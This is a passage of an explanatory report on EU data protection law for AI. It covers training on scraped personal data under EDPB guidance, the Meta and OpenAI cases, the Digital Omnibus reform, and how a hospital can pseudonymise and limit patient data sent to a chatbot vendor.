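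**Necessity.** The company must show that the personal data helps achieve the aim and that no less intrusive method, such as training without personal data, would work equally well. The answer depends on the kind of data. A model can learn German without Ahlers's telephone number, but it cannot answer questions about the chancellor if the developer has deleted the chancellor's name from all the training data.

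The EDPB wants developers to decide beforehand what to collect, consider synthetic data, filter out telephone and social security numbers by their format, and exclude sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping. It does not object to large datasets in themselves. A crawler that follows every link is harder to defend than one restricted to chosen sources, partly because its operator hardly knows what it has collected.

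The company then carries out a balancing test, weighing its interest against those of the people in the data. Ahlers has an interest in controlling what happens to his post, and that interest carries more weight the more private the information is. The EDPB also mentions a "chilling effect", where people may write less freely if they expect a model to be trained on everything they write or to help someone identify them. Benefits to the people concerned count in the company's favour.

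Whether AI can be trained on personal data without consent depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Under the draft, users can expect scraping if a platform is freely accessible and tells them it may happen, but not if it blocks scrapers and forbids AI training. Disclosing a practice in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that people expect it.

The draft gives one example that fails the balance and one that generally passes. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A developer of a text model generally can if it:

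- uses only freely accessible content that the data subjects have manifestly made public themselves;
- leaves out copyright material unless the rights holders have not objected to text and data mining;
- limits memorisation and problematic outputs;
- helps people to exercise their rights;
- publishes its sources.

The first condition is much narrower than ordinary practice. Ahlers's forum post may meet it, but his sister's blog does not, and much of the web is people writing about other people. The draft does not rule out that a developer with such pages could succeed, but the developer could not rely on the example.

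### Telling people and letting them object

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the data subject must normally inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's draft, a developer using twenty years of forum posts by perhaps millions of people, with no direct identifiers, may publish a notice instead, but a developer that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people, including their names and email addresses, must write to them.

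People may object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB suggests going further, with an unconditional opt-out before training starts and a waiting period between collecting the data and using it. It also proposes opt-out lists where people name accounts or sites to exclude. These help only people who know a developer exists, so someone who wanted to stay out of every model would have to find every developer and tell each one who they are.

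The EDPB says that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards in the balancing test. This is hard to apply because the draft lists excluding sensitive sources and pseudonymising data both as ways to comply with data minimisation, which is compulsory, and as measures that can tip the balance. A developer therefore cannot easily tell which of its precautions count as extra safeguards.

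### Why it helps to remove names early

Pseudonymising the pages before training can help with both the necessity and balancing tests. The developer replaces "Stefan Ahlers" with a placeholder or an invented name when cleaning the text. The EDPB's Opinion describes fake names and email addresses as particularly suitable for language models, where the real ones often make no difference to what the model learns. If the model later reproduces the forum post, its output will not name him.

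Replacing names before training only requires the developer to edit a file, whereas removing a name from a trained model is difficult. Early replacement also means that fewer employees, contractors and thieves ever have access to the original data.

Anonymising the text would take the training outside the GDPR, but replacing names is not enough to anonymise it. Replacing names may also leave the developer unable to find Ahlers's post if he objects, so the developer should apply its opt-out list first.

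### Special category data caught in scraping

Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so the company needs a different exception to use Ahlers's HIV status. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves might cover his forum post, but it does not cover his sister's blog.

In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if it contains only one sensitive item. Filters cannot guarantee that they remove every such item. If 1% of the two billion pages contained somebody's health data and a filter caught 99% of those, 200,000 would remain.

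The EDPB's draft looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them. The CJEU held that Article 9 binds a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice this meant checking a link when somebody asked, rather than vetting the whole web in advance. A developer may be able to use the same reasoning if:

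1. its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
2. it collects special category data only incidentally, despite trying not to;
3. it cannot realistically tell beforehand how much such data it will collect;
4. it takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

The developer applies those measures throughout the model's life. It filters data before collection, deletes sensitive data as soon as anyone finds it, tests whether attackers can extract such data, filters the chatbot's answers and keeps monitoring them.

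The first condition is the weak one, because Google can remove a link within minutes while the original page stays up, whereas a model may have absorbed the page. But without some such reasoning, almost any large web scrape would be unlawful, and the EDPB evidently does not want to say so. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the draft for admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily remove what a model has learned, but objects that its requirements do not always take these limits into account. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

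### When a model was trained unlawfully

According to the EDPB's Opinion, if an authority finds that the chatbot supplier had no valid legal basis, it can fine the supplier, restrict the processing, or order the supplier to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure is impossible and the measure is proportionate, it can order the supplier to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Whether the supplier could remedy the infringement by retraining the model is relevant to proportionality.

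The consequences for later use depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the developer uses it | Assessed case by case. If the developer relies on legitimate interests again, the earlier breach counts against it |
| The model contains personal data and another controller uses it | That controller must have checked, to an appropriate degree, that the training was not unlawful |
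| The model is anonymous | The breach does not affect later use, and the GDPR covers only new personal data, such as prompts |

The second row matters to the hospital if it runs a copy of the model itself. It should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement, since it could hardly claim not to know about a published decision. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. National law can be stricter. In Italy, nobody may use data that was processed in breach of data protection rules.

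In the case shown in the third row, a developer that collects data unlawfully may keep the benefit if it then succeeds in anonymising the model, which creates an awkward incentive. The EDPB answers that authorities can still punish the original breach.

### Meta

Meta's plan to train on Europeans' public posts became the main test of these rules. Opinion 28/2024 covers the plan, but the scraping draft does not, because Meta was using data from its own services.

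Meta first announced its plan to train AI on personal data without consent in 2024. noyb complained to eleven authorities, and Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2025 the DPC reported that Meta had responded to its recommendations with clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter outputs, among other changes. The DPC also required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. It allowed the training to go ahead without formally approving it.

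Adult users could object through a form or make their posts private. Objecting before 27 May 2025 kept existing posts out of the training. Later objections could affect only future training.

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta before that date. The court refused on 23 May 2025, after the summary examination that is usual in urgent cases. It followed the three steps:

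- Training AI is a legitimate purpose.
- Meta had no equally effective but milder means, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise completely and reliably.
- Meta's interest prevailed. It would use only posts that search engines could also find, without names, email addresses or postal addresses, and users had been told and could object.

The judges' reasoning on special category data was much like that in the EDPB's later draft. They reasoned that users who post publicly about themselves have made that data public. For data about third parties, they drew on *GC and Others*, so that the prohibition on processing would take effect when the person concerned asked for removal. Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its own urgent proceedings against Meta after the ruling. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from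 a Dutch foundation for lack of urgency, and neither court held a full trial.

noyb's strongest objection is to the necessity step. It argued that Meta could ask for consent, and that if only 10% of users agreed it would have enough text to learn European languages. Even the 7% who wanted the training in noyb's German survey would be about 19 million people if the figure held across Europe. Their posts might represent some dialects, ages and opinions badly, which is a reason for a developer to want everyone. It is not obviously a reason that overrides everyone's rights, and a summary hearing was a poor place to test it with evidence.

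noyb also pointed to the CJEU's 2023 judgment, which doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale processing, given its impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. Nor, in noyb's view, could Meta honour later requests for erasure once it had released a model for anyone to download. The Cologne judges had an answer to the point about expectations, since Meta had announced its plan. That works better for new posts than for a photograph caption from 2009.

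### OpenAI in Italy

OpenAI took its training data from the public web instead of from its own users. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Before it would lift the block, it required OpenAI to stop using a contract with users as the legal basis for training and to choose either consent or legitimate interests.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a suitable legal basis, had informed people inadequately, had not reported a data breach in March 2023 and had no proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy in the period. The company had meanwhile set up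 in Ireland, so the Garante referred any continuing infringements to the Irish authority.

A Rome court suspended the Garante's fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The case gives little guidance on whether training without consent is lawful, because the Garante had objected to the absence of a legal basis at launch, not to the use of legitimate interests as such, and annulling the fine does not by itself make the training lawful.

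### What the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle such questions by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, among other laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. Four of its proposals bear directly on AI training:

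- **Definition of personal data.** Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person with means reasonably likely to be used, even if somebody else could. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.
- **Pseudonymisation.** The Commission could set criteria for deciding when coded data is no longer personal for certain organisations.
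- **Article 88c.** Developers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test, safeguards and an unconditional right to object.
- **Special category data.** A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remained in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep it out.

The first part of the new definition resembles the ruling in EDPS v SRB. The part about later recipients goes further, because the CJEU held in Scania that data can be personal "indirectly" for a sender if the recipient can identify people.

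The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition of personal data in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. Accounts of their view on AI differ. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the regulators saw no need for Article 88c but, if it stayed, wanted a clearer assessment, a clearer right to object and more transparency. Agence Europe (2026) wrote that they favoured the article with safeguards. The two accounts are compatible in substance. The regulators thought the GDPR already allowed AI training on the basis of legitimate interests, so a new article would be harmless only if it added protection.

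### From deletion to return

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first removed much of this. Their February 2026 draft dropped the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymisation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed both changes. In their April draft, the member states also rejected Article 88c. Latvia argued in comments circulated in the Council that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

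Supporters of the reform were dismayed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that most of what remained had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. More than 30 industry associations asked for a delay. At the end of June, a group of states led by Germany got the item removed from the Council's agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

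Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and brought the AI clause back. The position that the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 differs from the Commission's proposal as follows:

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrower definition | Existing definition |
| Pseudonymisation | Criteria set by the Commission | New provision, with guidance from the EDPB |
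| AI training | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis, with the existing right to object |
| Special category data in AI | New exception | Use allowed with safeguards |
| Cookies | Websites must respect choices made in the browser | Proposal rejected, but more cookies exempt from consent |

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text containing the AI clause. Germany's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment, so it was not necessarily voting against the clause itself, which noyb lists it as supporting.

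### The dispute over Article 88bis

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the clause a "digital expropriation". On its reading, any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically count as a legitimate interest that overrides people's rights, including for data they entered decades ago and for people who were never the company's customers. The only safeguards mentioned, the right to object under Article 21 and the general duty to take suitable measures under Article 24, would apply anyway.

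Rudl describes a milder rule, in which Article 6 remains the legal basis. If so, the balancing test still applies, and Article 88bis mostly confirms what the EDPB already accepts. The chatbot supplier would still have to show that its interest outweighs Ahlers's, which noyb's reading would not require. Even on that reading, noyb's claim that companies would face virtually no restrictions looks exaggerated, because a rule about the legal basis does not repeal the requirements for data minimisation and security. But noyb's complaint about the safeguards is sound, because the Commission had offered people an opt-out that required no reasons, and the Council's version falls back on one that does.

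EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues that naming AI in the law risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. A judge weighing two interests may well give more weight to the one the legislature has singled out.

The case for the clause rests on legal certainty and competitiveness. Authorities can now weigh the same facts differently, as Hamburg's and Ireland's did with Meta, and a developer may spend millions on a model before learning that its training was unlawful. Large companies can afford the lawyers and the financial risk, but a start-up may not be able to. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne said that the Council's changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry paper, urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed.

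noyb replies that the rule would mainly help American and Chinese companies, since few European firms have comparable stores of data or the capital to use them. That is plausible for social media posts, though less so for the public web, which a European start-up can scrape too. Certainty is also doubtful as long as the two sides cannot agree on what the clause means. The lawyer Lokke Moerel, who is no opponent of AI training, wrote of the Commission's original version that it would "create more issues than they simplify".

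### Where the reform stands in December 2026

The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

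Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. That date now looks uncertain. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission have therefore not begun.

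## Personal data in the use of AI systems

A hospital that buys a finished chatbot leaves the disputes over training data to its supplier, but it processes personal data itself every time a doctor uses the chatbot. Suppose a doctor in Cologne asks it to draft a discharge letter for Stefan Ahlers and to check whether a new antibiotic is compatible with his HIV medication. His data may then pass through five stages:

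| Stage | What happens | Vendor's role | What protects Ahlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The doctor types the request | Processor | A code in place of his name |
| Retrieved records | Software adds passages from his file | Processor | Codes, if the software also replaces names in the added text |
| Output | The model drafts the letter | Processor | Human checking, because the finished letter has to name him |
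| Log | The vendor stores the prompt and the draft | Processor, while it follows the hospital's instructions | Codes limit the harm from a leak, and deletion ends the risk |
| Later training | The vendor trains its own model on the log | Controller | Anonymisation, or his explicit consent |

The hospital is the controller for the first four stages. It does not normally need Ahlers's consent for them, because it is using his data to treat him and its staff owe him professional secrecy.

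### From the prompt to the log

Before a doctor's prompt about Stefan Ahlers leaves the hospital, software replaces his name with a random code and stores the name and code on a hospital server. The software restores the name when the draft comes back. The chatbot does not need information from earlier requests, so the software can give Ahlers a new code each time, and nobody can use the codes to link the prompts about him. The doctor can also leave out details the task does not require. A check for drug interactions requires his medicines, and perhaps his age and kidney function, but not his date of birth or postcode.

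The coded prompt is still personal data for the vendor. Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, a processor takes the perspective of the controller it works for, which here is the hospital, and the hospital can look up the code. The hospital therefore needs a contract under Article 28 of the GDPR. Among other things, the contract must limit the vendor to the hospital's documented instructions, control its use of subcontractors and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. The codes do not remove these duties, but they do prevent a thief who reads the log from learning the patient's name. The thief would still learn that a man with HIV needs an antibiotic.

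Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the hospital's records and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model processes it. Even if the doctor types no names, the software may attach twelve old letters that contain them, so the hospital has to replace names in the assembled text. If each letter contains 20 names and the replacement software finds 99% of them, missing the rest at random, the chance that it catches every name is 0.99²⁴⁰, or 9%. Halving the miss rate would raise this to 30%. Attaching only the two most relevant letters, at the original miss rate, would raise it to 67%.

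The search must also respect the user's access rights. Otherwise the chatbot could show a physiotherapist a psychiatric letter that they could not open in the records system. Web search and connected apps add more recipients of personal data. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, records that in July 2026 the company added details for consumers about the data it shares when they connect another company's service.

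Restoring the names can introduce mistakes. If Ahlers's father appears in the letters and the software gives both men the same code because they share a surname, the father's heart attack may end up in the son's history.

The log is also personal data about the doctor, since it shows who asked what and when. The time can help identify the patient if a colleague knows that only one man went home that afternoon.

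### When the vendor uses the prompts for itself

A vendor that trains its own models on the log becomes a controller for that use. On the EDPB's reasoning, whether the prompts are personal data for the vendor then depends on its own means of identifying people. Coded prompts that are personal data while the vendor processes them for the hospital might therefore become anonymous when it uses them to train its own models. This leads to the odd result that a vendor could seem to escape the GDPR by disregarding its customer's instructions.

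When a vendor receives prompts containing patient data from a hospital as a processor, taking them out of the log for a new purpose is already processing of personal data. If the contract does not allow this, Article 28 of the GDPR makes the vendor liable as a controller. If the contract does allow it, the hospital is disclosing patients' data for someone else's purpose, so it needs a separate legal basis and a separate Article 9 exception, and it must inform the patients.

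The vendor also has considerable means of identifying patients itself. It knows which hospital and doctor sent each prompt, and when, and its models can recognise people from details in ordinary text. Many coded prompts would therefore remain personal data for the vendor. Legitimate interests might then supply a legal basis, but diagnoses also require an Article 9 exception, and the one for data that patients have made public does not cover their letters. In practice the vendor would probably need the patients' explicit consent, which only the hospital is in a position to request.

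The prompts are personal data under a literal reading of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 29100, whatever the vendor's role, because the hospital can look up the codes.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics, and keep the anonymised data for longer, if the contract permits it. A hospital should treat a clause allowing this as permission for a new purpose, because anonymising patients' data is itself processing.

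### What providers keep

A company often treats consumers' data differently from business customers' data. In 2025 Anthropic began training models on the chats of consumers who allow it. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* limits this change to the Free, Pro and Max plans. The table combines Anthropic's business terms with the retention periods in its *How long do you store my data?*.

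| | Consumer plans | Business services |
|---|---|---|
| Training | If the user allows it | Outside the 2025 change |
| Ordinary chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 30 days through the programming interface (API); saved chats up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chats kept for training | Up to 5 years, "de-identified" | – |
| Chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 | The same |
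| Feedback | 5 years | 5 years |
| No storage | Not offered | By agreement, with exceptions |

Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training on their chats if they wanted to keep using Claude. News reports at the time noted that the training switch in the pop-up was already on. If a provider relied on consent, a switch that was already on would not give valid consent, for the same reason as the pre-ticked box in Planet49. If it relied on legitimate interests, the switch would be an opt-out. Users can change their choice later, but their chats remain in training runs already under way and in finished models.

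Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies of six large American developers, including Anthropic, in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. OpenAI let consumers opt out and did not train on business customers' data by default.

The longer a vendor keeps prompts, the more a leak can expose. If the hospital's doctors send 500 prompts a day, a vendor that deletes them after 30 days holds about 15,000 at any time, while one that keeps them for five years ends up with more than 900,000.

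Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, to be stored for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who had agreed on zero retention. Anthropic explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. By default no employee can read the stored text, and a log records every exception. This is a reasonable security measure, but a vendor that stores prompts to enforce its own policy is processing them for its own purpose, so the hospital's contract should specify who is the controller for that processing.

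The processor can also depend on the sales channel. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the processor when customers use its own API, but the cloud provider is the processor when they use the same models through Amazon Bedrock.

These business terms do not apply if a doctor pastes a letter into a private account. The hospital then has no processor contract, and the provider may keep the text for years. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) warns that an employer may not know what its staff have submitted this way.

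### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

Stored chats can also become evidence. *The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to examine how ChatGPT uses their articles. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, and the two sides eventually agreed on 20 million from consumer accounts. OpenAI ran its own software over them to remove identifying details.

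In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The plaintiffs themselves estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of all chats, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

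The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but considered it sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the logs. They reasoned that chats unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still help decide whether OpenAI's use was fair. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, unlike people whose phones had been tapped.

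OpenAI (2025) had objected that removing identifying details cannot guarantee anonymity, citing the AOL searches, from which two of the *Times*'s own reporters had identified a user. OpenAI had an interest in disclosing as little as possible, but its argument agrees with the research on re-identification from text. The ruling does not refute that argument, because Stein had to decide whether Wang's orders were clearly erroneous or contrary to law. He found that they were "neither", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The judges did not have to decide whether the logs would be anonymous under the GDPR.

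The protective order would be relevant to that question under the EDPB's draft. Unlike a contractual ban on re-identification, it might count as a legal prohibition, because a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. However, it would not bind someone who stole the logs.

Court orders can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. In May 2025 Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. The obligation lasted until September and did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. This gives the hospital a strong reason to replace names before sending a prompt, since no court can order a vendor to produce names it never received.

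### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the data included IP addresses, the company's risk scores for flagged users, and conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters.

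Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the sale depended on a court order transferring users' chats without asking them again. The company's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying that under the deal as it then stood, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests for deletion.

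On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs will pay more than $32 million if the bankruptcy court approves the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults' data moves with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its privacy standards, but it announced no binding limits on what the buyer may do with adults' chats.

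Anonymising the chats would have protected users but defeated the stated purpose of the transfer, because nobody can return an anonymous chat history to its owner. Asking users for consent first would have been possible. Under the GDPR, a buyer that decides how to use the chats is a new controller and needs its own legal basis. It could not rely on consent given to Character.AI, because valid consent requires users to know who the controller is. A hospital's vendor can also go bankrupt, so the contract should require deletion or return of the data in that case.

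### What a chatbot says about real people

A model can produce personal data even if its developer trained it only on anonymous data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank uses patterns in an anonymous dataset to rate a new loan applicant as high risk, and that rating is personal data about the applicant.

Such an inference may also be special category data. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, the CJEU held that publishing a partner's name can reveal an official's sexual orientation and so falls under the stricter rules for special category data. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the court added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If the hospital's chatbot records that a patient takes HIV-prevention pills and is probably gay, the hospital has processed data on his sexual orientation, even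 if the guess is wrong. It would need an Article 9 exception, and the one for medical care is unlikely to cover speculation that is unnecessary for his treatment.

False statements raise a different problem, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI over a public figure's incorrect date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without also blocking other information about the person.

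In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a later version that searched the web no longer repeated the story. noyb replied that a warning does not make false data accurate and that the falsehood might remain in the model.

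A provider's argument that users know they are reading a prediction is weak when true details make an invented crime believable. Removing the man's name from the training data might not have helped, because a user can supply the name in the prompt and the model can then generate false claims about him.

The hospital is better placed than OpenAI to check the chatbot's output for accuracy, since it has the correct records. The chatbot can link each sentence of a draft to the passage it came from, so that the doctor can check it. If the doctor misses an invented penicillin allergy and saves the letter, the system may retrieve the allergy and include it in later prompts as fact.

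### What the hospital should do, in order

| Step | At the hospital | Principles in ISO/IEC 29100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Choose the tasks that need the chatbot, and send only the details and letters each one requires | Collection limitation; data minimization |
| Pseudonymise | Replace names in the assembled prompt, with a new code for each request | Data minimization; information security |
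| Restrict | Forbid training in the contract, shorten storage and block private accounts | Use, retention and disclosure limitation |
| Document | Record the data flows, the vendor's role and the tests, and tell patients | Accountability; openness, transparency and notice |
| Reassess | Repeat the tests when the model, the terms or the threats change | Privacy compliance |

Minimising the data comes first because software that removes names can miss one, and leaving a letter out avoids that risk. The strictest restriction is to run a downloadable model on the hospital's own computers, which leaves no log with a vendor, though such models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. The documentation should include a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before large-scale processing of health data.

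ISO/IEC 27701:2025 helps make these steps routine. It sets requirements for a privacy management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, audits and reviews through which an organisation handles personal data. The 2019 edition was an extension of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but organisations can adopt the 2025 edition on its own. The standard has separate controls for controllers and processors. A processor, for example, should use the data only for the purposes in its customer's instructions. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 27701, which they cannot do with the general principles of ISO/IEC 29100. A certificate does not prove compliance with the GDPR, and the hospital should check that the vendor's certificate covers the chatbot and not just other parts of its business.

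Some events call for immediate reassessment. If the hospital's table of codes is stolen, data that was anonymous for an independent research institute may become personal, and the EDPB expects the organisation it was stolen from to check whether it must report a breach. A change in the vendor's terms can also call for reassessment. A hospital that had told patients its vendor stored nothing would have had to correct that notice before moving to a Mythos-class model in June 2026.
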